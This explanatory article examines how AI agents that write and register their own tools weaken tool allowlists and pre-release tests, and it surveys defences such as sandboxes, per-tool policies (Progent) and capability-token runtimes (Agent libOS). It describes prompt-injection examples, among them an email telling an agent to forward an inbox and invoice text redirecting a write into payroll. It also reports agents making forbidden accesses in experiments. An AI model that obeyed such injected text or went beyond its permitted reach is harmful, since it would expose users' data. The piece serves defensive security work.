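# Agents that build their own tools: what fixed tool allowlists and pre-deployment tests still tell us

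## Agents that write their own tools, and the two safeguards this affects

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. The model produces only text, so a program around it, called the harness, carries out actions such as reading a file, sending an email or fetching a web page. The harness offers the model a set of tools, which are named operations the model can request, each with a description and a list of arguments. A coding agent usually has tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. A customer service agent might have one tool that looks up an order and another that issues a refund.

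People who deploy agents rely on two safeguards that depend on this set of tools. They list the tools the agent may use, and before release they test the agent with those tools to learn what it can do and how it behaves. Both safeguards work well enough as long as the set stays the same. But an agent that can write and run code can make new tools after release, and then the list and the test results may both be out of date.

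### How an agent calls a tool

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the exchange between model and harness as a loop. With the harness's permission check included, it runs like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with a schema for each tool: its name, its description and the format of its arguments.
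2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments, for example `read_file` with the path `march.csv`.
3. The harness checks the request against its rules.
4. If the rules allow the call, the harness runs the code behind the tool.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either requests another call or finishes.

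The model receives only a tool's schema and result, not its code, so it cannot tell from the schema whether the tool does more than described. An agent that has just written a tool still has the code in its context, but a second agent that finds the tool in a shared catalogue a month later has only the description.

Where the code runs also affects whether the developer can check a call before it runs. For most tools, the developer's own application carries out step 4, so the developer can put any check in front of it. Anthropic runs a few tools on its own servers, including web search and code execution, and the loop can repeat several times there before the developer's application gets a reply. A check in the developer's harness usually comes too late for those calls.

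### What the harness can check, and what it leaves to other controls

A tool allowlist specifies the tools, or patterns of tool calls, that an agent may use, and a denylist specifies those it may not use. With an approval prompt, the harness shows a person a proposed call and waits for a yes or no.

Anthropic's permissions guide for its Agent SDK, a software library for building agents, shows how one current product combines them. The harness first runs any hooks, which are the developer's own checking code. It then looks for a matching deny rule, then for a rule that requires a prompt. After that it applies the session's permission mode and looks for a matching allow rule. If none of these steps decides whether the call can run, the harness passes it to a function in the developer's application, which can ask the user. A deny rule applies even in the mode that skips nearly all prompts.

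In this library, the `allowed_tools` setting approves the listed tools in advance but leaves the others available. In the mode that bypasses permissions, a list containing only `Read` still lets the agent run shell commands and write files. A developer who wants the list to act as a limit has to combine it with a mode that refuses any call that would otherwise prompt for permission. Even then, some unlisted calls go through, such as read-only shell commands. Before relying on any allowlist, it helps to check how the harness handles unlisted calls.

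Approval prompts vary just as much. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a published standard that lets a separate program, called a tool server, offer tools to a harness. Its current text, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call but leaves the interface design to each application.

A sandbox is an environment, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, that limits which files, processes and networks code can reach. A credential is a password, key or similar proof that a program presents to a service to act there. Neither depends on the name of the tool that started the code. Together they largely determine the agent's authority, meaning the effects it can actually bring about. An effect is a change or disclosure in the world, such as writing a file or sending data.

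An agent's authority is different from its action surface, which is everything it can currently ask for, including tools it has made. An agent can gain ten tools without gaining authority if they all run inside the same tight sandbox. Its authority can also grow a great deal with no new tools if someone puts a more powerful password in its environment.

### Three ways the action surface grows

The simplest way for an agent to make a tool is to save a script and run it again later with different arguments. This leaves the tool list unchanged because the script runs through a general-purpose execution tool, such as a shell or a Python interpreter. Many agents have such a tool, and it runs whatever code it receives.

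Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CUAWright*, built a harness for web and desktop tasks in which the model's only action is a command in bash, the standard Linux command line. They write the programs available to the agent at step $t$ as

$$P_t = P_{env} \cup P_{agent}(w_t)$$

where $P_{env}$ is the set of programs that came with the environment and $P_{agent}(w_t)$ is the set that the agent has written into its workspace folder $w_t$. The second set grows as the agent works, while the space of actions stays fixed. In one task the agent had to find medical records among the files on a desktop. It wrote a program that pasted all the images into a single composite, and read that instead of opening them one at a time.

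An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one code file in 89 of 105 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop jobs. The agent had only one tool on its list, but it produced 776 executable files in total and used 192 of them (24.7%) in at least two separate commands. The reuse figure is probably too high, because running a script again after fixing a bug seems to count. *GenericAgent* (2026), which describes a harness with nine tools, states that the code-running tool alone would in theory be enough for any task.

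Registration also gives the new code a name that the harness recognises. In *SEARL* (2026), a method for training agents that build up a stock of tools, the model uses one predefined tool to make others. It supplies a name, a description, the arguments and the code, and the harness creates the new tool and runs it immediately.

In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present INSTRMCP, a system that connects coding agents to instruments in physics laboratories. No fixed library of tools could cover the variety of experiments, so the server accepts new tools while it is running. Each consists of a Python function, a schema for its arguments and a description that the agent sees alongside the built-in tools. The server loads the function into the Python session that controls the instruments, so the new tool can directly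 access every instrument connected there. New tools go through the same consent prompts and code scanner as built-in ones. Cai, Cheng and colleagues caution that nobody has tested the scanner against an adversary, and that a determined caller could in principle get round it.

Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2025) provides for this kind of growth. A server that has declared support for it should notify the harness when its list of tools changes, but the notification does not approve the new tool. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, classifies harnesses by whether they allow such changes. Aider and most of the agents that researchers built for benchmarks fix their tools at the start, while Gemini CLI, Cline and OpenCode can gain tools during a session. The agents that researchers measure most often therefore generally have fixed tool lists.

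An agent may use a tool that another agent wrote. In *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated society of agents, an agent can write a tool and propose it through the society's governance system. Once the proposal passes, every agent in the society can call the tool.

The last way an agent can gain tools is by installing them. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of work, and a tool server can add a whole set of tools at once. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) examine an assistant that operates a user's files, browser and accounts, and that users extend with skills and plugins. They argue that each extension brings new code, prompts and permissions into the part of the system that everything else has to trust, and that it inherits the privileges of the program around it. Their paper is a design argument and reports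 no measurements of its own. But INSTRMCP's shared Python session is a working example of code inheriting privileges in this way, whether the code is written on the spot or comes from elsewhere.

### Tools for one task and tools that stay

Some created tools disappear with the task that produced them, and others remain for later ones. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, draw a similar line between changes an agent makes during a task and changes it makes between tasks. They define an agent system as

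$$\Pi = (\Gamma, \{\psi_i\}, \{C_i\}, \{W_i\})$$

where $\Gamma$ is the control flow, $\psi_i$ the underlying models, $C_i$ the context (prompts and memory) and $W_i$ the available tools. An agent that changes its tools in the light of experience becomes a new system $\Pi'$, even if the model and the prompt are exactly as before. Whoever tested $\Pi$ has, strictly speaking, not tested $\Pi'$. How much that matters in practice is an empirical question.

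Language-model agents have been saving the tools they write since at least 2023. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing programs. The harness ran each program, returned any errors for another attempt, and used a second instance of GPT-4 to check whether the task was complete. If it was, the harness saved the program in a skill library with a description of what it did. For each new task, the harness retrieved the five most relevant programs. The library could be reused in a new Minecraft world and by a different agent, AutoGPT, which then completed some tasks it had failed without the library.

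*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, splits the work between models. An expensive model writes a Python function from three worked examples, tests it on three more and packages it with instructions. A cheaper model then uses the function on every later problem of that type. A third model, the dispatcher, keeps the store of finished tools and determines whether a new request fits one of them. Both systems store a program only after testing that it works, but neither tests what else the program could access. That omission was reasonable for Minecraft and word puzzles.

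By 2026, some stored tools could operate laboratory equipment. INSTRMCP saves its registered tools to disk and reloads them when the server restarts, so a research group's custom tools accumulate from session to session. For their benchmark, Cai, Cheng and colleagues emptied the registry before each task so that tools from one task could not help with the next, and they turned on automatic approval so that the runs could go unattended. Both choices make sense for comparing models fairly, but they mean that in all 1,850 runs the agent started with no custom tools and nobody answered the consent prompt. A laboratory that has used the system for six months may well have both a collection of custom tools and a person answering the prompt.

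### A reporting agent with four tools

Suppose a company uses an agent to prepare its monthly financial report. The agent's allowlist has four entries:

- `read_file`, which reads files in one project folder
- `write_file`, which writes files in the same folder
- `run_python`, which runs Python code
- `http_get`, which fetches data from one host

The company tested the agent with only these four tools before release. Some weeks later, the agent has to match the payments on a bank statement to the company's invoices. It writes a script, `reconcile.py`, with `write_file`, runs it with `run_python`, fixes an error and gets the right answer. The job will recur next month, so the agent registers the script as a tool named `reconcile`, with a one-line description and two file names as arguments. This harness accepts registrations from Python code, so the agent needs no other tool to register it.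 From then on, the harness offers the model five tools. For this job, it now receives a short request containing a name that nobody at the company chose, instead of Python code to run.

A strict allowlist of the four tools would refuse a call to `reconcile`, because that name is not on it. But the agent can run the same file through `run_python`, which is on the list. What the script can then read, change or send depends on what the Python process can reach, which the list does not specify.

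A test run with those four tools may still describe the agent as well as it ever did if `reconcile` only saves a few minutes a month. But a year's worth of such tools might let the agent finish jobs it failed in the test, or do in one call what the testers only saw it do step by step.

Both questions involve the word "capability", which has two unrelated meanings here. In AI evaluation, a capability is an ability, and a capability test measures what a model or agent can do. In computer security, a capability is a permission in the form of an unforgeable token that lets its holder perform specified operations on a specified resource, such as reading the files in one folder. Capability-scoped execution uses the security sense and requires such a token for every effect, whichever tool requests it. (MCP has a third use, in which a server "declares a capability" to announce that it supports some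 feature.) The reporting agent may well be able to write a program that sends the company's ledger to a stranger, but whether it has permission to send anything is a separate matter, and the company can change that permission without changing the model.

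## What a tool allowlist restricts once an agent can run code

An allowlist limits which tools an agent may call. It limits what the agent can do to a company's files, accounts and network only as far as those tools are themselves limited. For most tools, the developer wrote the code and knows what it can do. But a tool that runs any code the agent writes can do anything its process has permission to do, which often includes everything the other tools on the list can do.

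### How a harness checks one call

Anthropic documents the check in detail for Claude Code, its coding agent. A rule is a tool name, such as `Bash` for the shell, optionally followed by a pattern, as in `Bash(npm test *)`, where the asterisk stands for any text. Claude Code, too, checks deny rules first and applies the first rule that matches, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Denying a tool by name alone also hides it from the model.

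Suppose the model issues the command `npm test && git push`, which runs a project's tests and then uploads the code to a shared server. The harness splits the line into its two commands and checks each one. The allow rule above covers `npm test`. If no rule covers `git push`, the harness prompts the user, who can approve it once or turn off future prompts for that command. If the user turns them off, the harness saves an allow rule for `git push` and applies it to later sessions in the same project. An allowlist can therefore grow much longer in the months after a team reviews it, even if the agent has made no tools.

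An allow rule can also cover every tool from a named tool server. Since a server can add tools during a session, such a rule presumably approves tools that did not exist when the developer wrote it.

The harness checks these rules against the text of the request. It can match the words `npm test`, but the tests are programs whose contents do not appear in the request. Anthropic acknowledges that a deny or ask rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". Rules about file paths cover the built-in file tools and the file commands that the harness recognises, but not a script that opens files itself. Anthropic recommends a sandbox to restrict such scripts. A University of Vermont guide describes two routes to the same files, one through the agent's file tools and the other through the shell and the programs it starts, and a control on one route does not automatically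 cover the other.

### Why removing a tool may remove nothing

Write $e(t)$ for the set of effects that tool $t$ can bring about in a particular deployment, given the process it runs in and the credentials that process can use. The reach of a list $A$ is everything that at least one of its tools can do:

$$\mathrm{reach}(A) = \bigcup_{t \in A} e(t)$$

Now suppose the list contains a general-purpose execution tool $u$, and another tool $t$ whose effects all lie within those of $u$. Then

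$$e(t) \subseteq e(u) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{reach}(A \setminus \{t\}) = \mathrm{reach}(A)$$

Removing $t$ from the allowlist can only take away effects in $e(t)$. Every one of those is also in $e(u)$, and $u$ is still on the list, so the agent can still produce them, though it loses a convenient way to do so. Putting $t$ on a denylist has the same result.

If the agent writes a tool $c$ that runs as ordinary code under $u$, then $e(c) \subseteq e(u)$, so neither registering $c$ nor refusing to register it changes the agent's reach. Registering $c$ can extend that reach if the harness runs registered tools somewhere with more access than $u$ has. For example, INSTRMCP, the laboratory system, loads new tools into the Python session that controls the instruments. If an agent's own shell cannot reach those instruments, registering a tool there extends its reach.

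The formula takes the union of what each tool can do separately, but the true reach of an allowlist can be larger because an agent can combine tools. For example, an agent can disclose a file by reading it with one tool and putting the contents into a message with another, although neither tool could do so alone. Removing $t$ still does not reduce this reach if an execution tool can do and return everything $t$ could, because the execution tool can also replace $t$ in such combinations.

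### The reporting agent's list

The reporting agent has `read_file` and `write_file` for one project folder, `http_get` for one host, and `run_python`. Suppose the company runs Python under an ordinary user account with normal network access. The table compares this setup with one where a sandbox confines Python to the project folder and blocks the network.

| Effect | Tool listed for it | Can Python do it without a sandbox? | Can Python do it in the sandbox? |
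|---|---|---|---|
| Read files in the project folder | `read_file` | Yes | Yes |
| Write files in the project folder | `write_file` | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch data from the approved host | `http_get` | Yes | No |
| Read the user's other files | None | Yes | No |
| Send data to other hosts | None | Yes | No |
| Send email from the finance account | None | Only with the account's credentials | No |

Without the sandbox, the company can delete the other three tools from the list without changing what the agent can do. If someone in the finance department removes `http_get` to keep data from leaving the company, the agent can still use Python to contact that host and any other. The created tool `reconcile` makes no difference either, as long as it runs with the same access as `run_python`. Two of the effects that Python makes possible have no entry on the list, so someone reading it could wrongly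 conclude that the agent is confined to one folder and one host.

With the sandbox, `http_get` becomes the agent's only route to the network, because the harness makes its requests outside the sandbox. The tool's restriction to one host now works as intended, and removing the tool cuts the agent off from the network. `read_file` and `write_file` remain redundant, but this does little harm because Python can reach only the same folder.

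The company could also remove `run_python`. The agent's reach would then shrink to the first three rows, provided nothing else on the machine runs the files it writes. But the agent could no longer run `reconcile.py`, so it would have to match the payments by reading the statement and invoices as text, which is slower and probably less accurate.

### What one inventory found

In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to the commercial coding agent used in preparing the paper. Takashita asked the agent to list every tool its harness offered and sort the tools into ten classes of effect, from writing a file to contacting a person. It listed 143 tools. It could see 43 at the start of the session and had to run a search to load the other 100. Takashita had expected the later tools to add new kinds of effect, but the first 43 already covered all ten classes.

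Takashita then took each class in turn, removed every tool whose declared effects included it, except the shell, and asked whether the agent could still bring it about. The classes split evenly:

| Still reachable through the shell | No longer reachable |
|---|---|
| Writing a file in the sandbox | Changing an external service |
| Starting a process | Publishing to a public place |
| Reaching the network | Reaching a person |
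| Changing the code repository | Starting another agent |
| Reading secrets in the environment | Acting at a future time |

The effects in the right-hand column need a credential that the shell did not have. Blocking them took both the missing credential and the allowlist, although Takashita credits only the missing credential. If the named messaging tools had stayed on the list, the agent could still have contacted people through them. Removing only the shell blocked even less, since the agent lost one class, reading environment secrets, and kept the other nine through named tools.

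This evidence is thin because it covers one session with one product, and the agent did the classification itself from the tools' descriptions. Nobody tested whether the effects were possible. The inventory also left out the permission rules that the harness applies to individual calls, so some of the "reachable" effects might have led to a prompt or a refusal. The even split reflects how that session was set up and is not an estimate for other agents. A tighter sandbox would move rows from the left column to the right, and a password left in the environment might move them back. The inventory does show that the condition in the argument, $e(t) \subseteq e(u)$, can plausibly hold for everyday effects in a product that people use.

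Takashita's other test used ordinary software instead of an agent's tool list. A trading application had an AI component that was not supposed to place orders, and an existing test searched one source file for names on a denylist. The denylist was out of date. It included `place_order`, which appeared nowhere in the program, but omitted the functions that placed and sold orders. Takashita built a reachability check, which follows every chain of function calls it can find from each entry point and reports any that end in an operation the entry point may not use. When Takashita planted eight holes in a copy of the program, such as an order placed through a helper function, the denylist caught two and the reachability check caught all eight.

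Since the same person built the check and chose the holes, the perfect score is weak evidence of how the check would do on holes planted by someone else. On a second application, the check did worse at first. It reported three entry points that led to dangerous operations when there were 11, because it did not recognise two programming features that the first application had never used. Takashita fixed both problems, and the check then caught two further planted holes. The result is even harder to apply to agents, because a reachability check needs source code, and an agent with an execution tool can write new code after the check has finished.

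*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that developers at Zup, a Brazilian technology company, use every day. The team came to a similar conclusion from experience: restricting one tool is ineffective when the agent can do the same thing through another. They recommend setting safety rules across all the tools, but they do not report how often the problem occurred, and they still consider enforcement across tools an open question.

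### When an allowlist does bind

The argument fails whenever $t$ has effects that $u$ lacks, and it does not apply at all if the list contains no execution tool. If a customer service agent can only look up orders and issue refunds, removing the refund tool stops it from issuing refunds, because the developer wrote the code behind each tool and the agent cannot run any other code. For agents like this one, an allowlist is an effective limit that takes little effort to set up. However, the developer has to recognise execution tools that go by other names. For example, a tool that runs a project's tests runs whatever code the tests contain, so an agent that can edit the tests can use the tool to run code it has written.

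An allowlist can also restrict an agent whose execution tool runs in a sandbox, as in the last column of the reporting agent's table. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes Boundary-Bench, a framework for running coding benchmarks under limits enforced by Linux. It sends network traffic through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure, makes files read-only outside a small workspace, and runs the agent under an account without special privileges. Every process the agent starts inherits these limits, whether the code came from a shell command or a saved script. Once $e(u)$ is small, the list controls whatever the harness does for the agent from outside the sandbox.

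A missing credential can have the same effect for a particular service. A script cannot send email from the finance account without a credential for it. This protection is easy to lose, though. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent whose container holds passwords and keys in environment variables, a common place for program settings. Any shell command in that container can read them. The case is an illustration without measurements, but it matters for Takashita's results, where reading environment secrets was among the effects that stayed reachable. The effects in the other column stay out of reach only as long as those secrets do not include a suitable credential. Keeping the credential in the harness and having the harness make the authenticated request avoids this problem.

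An allowlist can reduce mistakes even when it doesn't limit what the agent is able to do. An agent that has no tool for deleting records is less likely to delete them by accident than one that sees such a tool in every request. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, describes deny patterns for shell commands as guardrails against accidents, not security against a determined process. The instructor's settings allow every shell command except those matching about 20 patterns that would cause well-known disasters. To handle other mistakes, the instructor backs up code and reviews changes, and advises students not to start with the same settings.

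Fewer tools also give an attacker fewer ways to exploit the agent. *Lingering Authority* (2026) considers an agent that reads misleading text in a code repository and misuses a legitimate tool that has more access than the task needs. Its experiment keeps the sandbox the same and changes only what the model can request. The paper presents smaller tool lists as a way to reduce avoidable risk while the sandbox still enforces the boundary.

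Named tools also make approval prompts more useful. Zup's agent has an approval mode in which it can read files freely but needs a person's consent to edit a file or run a shell command. This only works because reading has its own tool. If the agent did everything through the shell, the harness would have to ask the user before every file read or predict what each command was likely to do.

Logs benefit in a similar way. Zup's system records every tool call, and Pinto and colleagues use the records to investigate failed runs, meet compliance requirements, and find tools whose arguments confuse the model. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) present a harness that records permission decisions and tool calls so that developers can replay them later. They claim that this makes an agent easier to inspect, but they make no formal safety guarantee. A reviewer can understand a log entry for `http_get`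 with a web address in seconds, whereas an entry for `run_python` may contain 200 lines of code. A call to `reconcile` with two file names is also easy to read, but it helps the reviewer only if the log identifies which version of the script ran.

### Policies for individual tools

A developer can make an allowlist much more precise by setting conditions on each tool's arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a policy language for this, mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, sets conditions on its arguments, and specifies a fallback, such as asking the user or returning an error message. When the model requests a call, Progent checks the forbid rules for that tool before the allow rules, and blocks the call if no rule matches.

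In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. This involves summarizing the user's recent emails and posting the summary to the user's own Slack account. By that point in the task, the policy allows `read_emails` with `recent=20` and `send_slack_msg` with the user's name as the recipient. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call even if the model follows the instruction, and the agent can still finish the original job.

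Writing a new policy for every request would take too long, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. For a proposed policy $P'$, a program called an SMT solver, which decides whether logical conditions can hold together, checks whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Progent applies a policy update automatically if the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked. Any other update needs approval. A manipulated model can propose a dangerous permission, but Progent will not add it without that approval.

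Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted injections. When GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks either way. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. More recent models had lower rates on AgentDojo even without Progent, but it still reduced them, from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.

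These results came from a setup that approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so the reviewer's workload was small. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make errors when they write policies by hand, and that automatic updates still depend on the language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver partly addresses the second objection because the model cannot expand its own permissions. But the objection applies in full when the approver accepts everything, so the low attack rates in that setup, though more impressive, provide a weaker guarantee.

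For an agent that can run code, the bigger limitation is that $A(P)$ contains calls, while the company cares about effects. For `read_emails`, the two correspond closely because a developer knows what the tool does with each value of `recent`. But the argument to `run_python` is a program, so a rule that accepts any program permits everything in $e(u)$, however strict the rules for the other tools are. A rule that accepts only programs matching a text pattern has the same weakness as the shell rules, since a program's text doesn't reliably show what it will do. The guarantee that permissions can only shrink without approval still holds for the calls, but it no longer usefully limits their effects.

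A rule for `reconcile`, a script the agent wrote, can specify which two files it may receive, but whoever writes the rule has to know what the script does with them. If the agent later edits the script, the same calls may have different effects, and the existing policy would still allow them.

Shi and colleagues' results show how much a policy depends on knowing what a tool does. Most of the attacks that got past the automatic policies on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. They doubt that even people could have told the tools apart without knowing in advance which to trust. They also tested Progent with OpenHands, a coding agent, but used the AgentDojo tasks, where the tools have fixed meanings. The OpenHands version checks tools that the agent reaches through MCP and cannot protect built-in tools that bypass MCP.

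In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) trace the difficulty to a difference between agents and ordinary software. An Android app generally has a fixed purpose, so its developer can decide which permissions it needs and others can check its code. An agent in effect writes many programs as it works, so there is no fixed program to analyse beforehand. They warn that checks on the final tool calls can leave gaps. Some designs have the agent write its plan as code, which is analysed before it runs, but these also assume that the agent has "semantically-meaningful tools".

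A browser agent's tools are often clicks and keystrokes, and a company can infer almost nothing about what the agent may buy or send from a rule about where it may click. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss ceLLMate, which applies its rules to the messages that the browser sends to websites, because a purchase produces a recognisable message whichever clicks led to it. For coding agents, *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) bases permissions on types of effect, such as reading a file, and on the paths or commands they may involve. That design still relies on the sandbox to control what an approved command goes on to do.

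## Limiting what any code can affect: capability-scoped execution

A rule about tool calls does little once a call can contain a whole program, so capability-scoped execution checks each effect when it happens, such as when a program opens a file for writing. Tools the agent creates must pass the same checks as tools the developer supplied.

### Capability tokens and the confused deputy

In a capability system, a program can use only the resources for which it holds a capability token, and it can pass on that token or a weaker version of it. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, traces capability-based security to Dennis and Van Horn in 1966. The related principle of least privilege, under which a program holds only the permissions its job requires, goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975.

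Most everyday software instead runs under a user's account and can use whatever that account can use, even when it is acting for someone with less access. Norm Hardy described the resulting problem in "The Confused Deputy" (1988). *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones, where an app without location permission gets the phone's location through the settings app, which has that permission.

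The tool that the reporting agent created could also become a confused deputy. Suppose `reconcile` runs with access to the company's whole finance drive, and a second agent, which may read only invoices, calls it with the path of the payroll file. The tool cannot check whether its caller is allowed to see payroll. If callers had to supply a token for each file instead of a path, the call would fail because the second agent has no token for payroll.

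Classical systems trust a program to protect its tokens and to reduce the permissions they carry before passing them on. As Noyan points out, a language model can't be given that job, so something outside the agent has to decide which permissions each task gets.

### What a sandbox cannot tell apart

A sandbox limits whatever code the agent writes, but it applies the same limits to everything a process does. If the reporting agent matches bank payments and later drafts a letter to a supplier in the same process, both jobs can open the bank statements. The operating system receives the same request from the same account in each case, with nothing to identify the job. The company could start a fresh sandbox for each job, but the stages of a single job would still share the same limits.

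*Lingering Authority* tests PORTICO, a monitor that sits between the model and its tools and controls which permissions the model has at each step. The main experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a mid-sized coding model. In 17 scenarios with forbidden resources within the agent's reach, the agent broke the task's rules in every run with full access, in 86% of runs in a coarse sandbox, and in 82% with a fixed allowlist. It never broke them in 85 runs with PORTICO.

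In a smaller comparison, the agent ran 20 times under each of the ordinary setups. It finished its task every time, but also made one forbidden access to a local file in each run. That access used the same kind of operation as the legitimate work, so a rule based on the kind of operation could not block one and allow the other. With PORTICO, the agent finished all 20 runs without the forbidden access.

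These zeros show that PORTICO enforced its rules, but they are weak evidence that the rules were good, since the scorer counted violations of the same written contract that PORTICO enforced. A sandbox with rules for individual files would presumably also have done better than the coarse one, but someone would have to rewrite those rules for every task.

### How Agent libOS admits an operation

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime built for agents that change after deployment. An agent runs as a process with its own identity, memory and working directory, and the runtime keeps the list of tools separate from the record of permissions. The central design rule is that growth in the first does not imply growth in the second:

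$$\Delta^{+}A_p \not\Rightarrow \Delta^{+}C_p^{\mathrm{ext}} \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta^{+}A_p \not\Rightarrow \Delta^{+}\mathcal{M}_p$$

Here $A_p$ is the action surface of process $p$, $C_p^{\mathrm{ext}}$ is its authority over resources that already exist or lie outside the runtime, and $\mathcal{M}_p$ is the limit on its current task. $\Delta^{+}$ denotes an expansion or, for the task limit, a relaxation. An agent can therefore register ten tools, load a skill and start a helper process without gaining access to any existing file. The reach argument established this only for created tools that run with the same access as an existing execution tool, whereas Agent libOS is designed to guarantee it for all created tools.

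There are deliberate exceptions. A process that creates a new object in the runtime's memory gets a token for that object. A software package that the operator has accepted can come with permissions for a new private workspace. The operator can also grant more authority later. Adding a tool to the list does not by itself grant any of these permissions.

When a process $p$ makes a request $r$, the runtime allows it only if six conditions all hold:

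$$\mathrm{OpAdmit}(p,r) \equiv \mathrm{live}(p) \wedge \mathrm{cap}(C_p,r) \wedge \mathrm{ceiling}(\mathcal{M}_p,r) \wedge \mathrm{policyOrHuman}(p,r) \wedge \mathrm{budget}(p,r) \wedge \mathrm{primitive}(r)$$

- **live:** The request comes from an identified process that is still running.
- **cap:** The process holds a capability token for this operation on this resource. A token can have an expiry time or a limited number of uses, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. A process can give a helper the same authority or less, never more.
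- **ceiling:** The operation falls within the limit for the current task. This lets an operator issue a broad token for general use and a narrow limit for today's job. The condition restricts the agent only if the operator has written such a limit.
- **policyOrHuman:** A fixed policy or a person approves the operation. Approval can't make up for a missing token.
- **budget:** Enough remains of the process's allowances, which cover things like tool calls, bytes written and processor time. The runtime also charges a helper's use to the process that started it, so starting helpers does not get round the limit.
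- **primitive:** The request goes through one of the runtime's own basic operations, such as writing a file. That operation works out which resource the request really refers to, and the checks happen there.

The last condition makes the scheme work for created tools. An agent in Agent libOS writes its tools in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and they run in a separate program called Deno. The tool's code can reach the runtime only through a function called `libos.syscall`, and the runtime rejects code that tries to import other modules. Requests made through that function use the same basic operations as the built-in tools.

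### Two writes by the same created tool

Suppose the company moves its reporting agent to Agent libOS, and the agent rewrites `reconcile` in TypeScript. The operator has given the process a token to read and write files in `/finance/reports` and a task limit that allows file writes.

When the agent registers `reconcile`, the runtime stores the source code, a hash that identifies this exact version, and the tool's description. The agent now has one more tool, but its token is unchanged. In March it calls `reconcile`, which matches the payments and requests permission to write the results to the reports folder. In April, text hidden in a supplier's invoice causes the model to give a different output path that leads out of the reports folder and into payroll, and a person in a hurry approves it.

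| Condition | Write to `/finance/reports/march.csv` | Write to `/finance/reports/../payroll/april.csv` |
|---|---|---|
| Process is running | Yes | Yes |
| Process holds a token for the resource | Yes | No, the path leads to `/finance/payroll` |
| Task limit allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Policy or a person approves | Yes, by policy | Yes, by mistake |
| Budget remains | Yes | Yes |
| Request uses a basic operation | Yes | Yes |
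| Result | File written | Request refused |

The runtime resolves the path before it looks for a token, so the detour through `/finance/reports` does not help. It would also refuse the second write if the agent had put the path inside the script, renamed the tool or built a new one for the purpose. (The table leaves out a separate check on where the data came from, which matters later.)

This protection has two gaps. First, the tokens belong to the process, not the tool, so `reconcile` could overwrite any other report in the folder, although it needs to write only one file. L3M, a runtime that requires each created tool to declare its own permissions, addresses this. Second, if the company keeps `run_python` as an ordinary Python interpreter, its scripts can open files without going through the runtime. Zhang acknowledges that the same is true of any shell command or native program the operator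 authorizes, and recommends containers or virtual machines where it matters. The company would need to drop `run_python` or put it in a sandbox.

### What the tests of Agent libOS cover

Zhang tested the permission checks with 33 scripted tasks that followed a fixed plan instead of using a model. The tasks covered files, shell commands, memory, code repositories, remote services and created tools, and some included attempts to gain authority by registering tools or starting helper processes. All 33 tasks passed both the success and safety checks. The runtime performed 119 effects, none of them unauthorized, and refused none of 119 permitted attempts.

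Zhang also ran the same plans with parts of the system missing. A bare wrapper that passed calls straight to the tools performed 29 effects, 20 of them unauthorized. With a confirmation step added, the wrapper still allowed 20 unauthorized effects. Removing the separation between processes' memories from the full runtime allowed two unauthorized effects, and letting helpers inherit authority without reduction allowed one.

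Removing the approval step let none through. The other conditions may have been enough for these tasks, or few of the tasks may have depended on approval. Either way, the suite gives little evidence about how much approval adds. It also includes no comparison with an operating-system sandbox, because the baseline labelled "sandbox_only" only filtered tools by category.

A further 42 runs used a real model. Twelve of these covered four workflows, three times each: maintaining a code repository, handling a customer's refund in a browser, comparing research sources and analysing data. The browser workflow included a planted instruction that the agent was supposed to ignore. All 12 runs met the safety and usefulness criteria, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Even if the runs were independent, an agent that failed 22% of the time would pass 12 in a row about one time in 20.

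The other 30 runs compared two ways of showing tools to the model. With each method, the agent reached the right outcome in all 15 runs, and 13 of the 15 were correct in every respect, including the route taken and a proper finish. Loading tool descriptions on demand cut the average prompt text by about a third but took more model calls.

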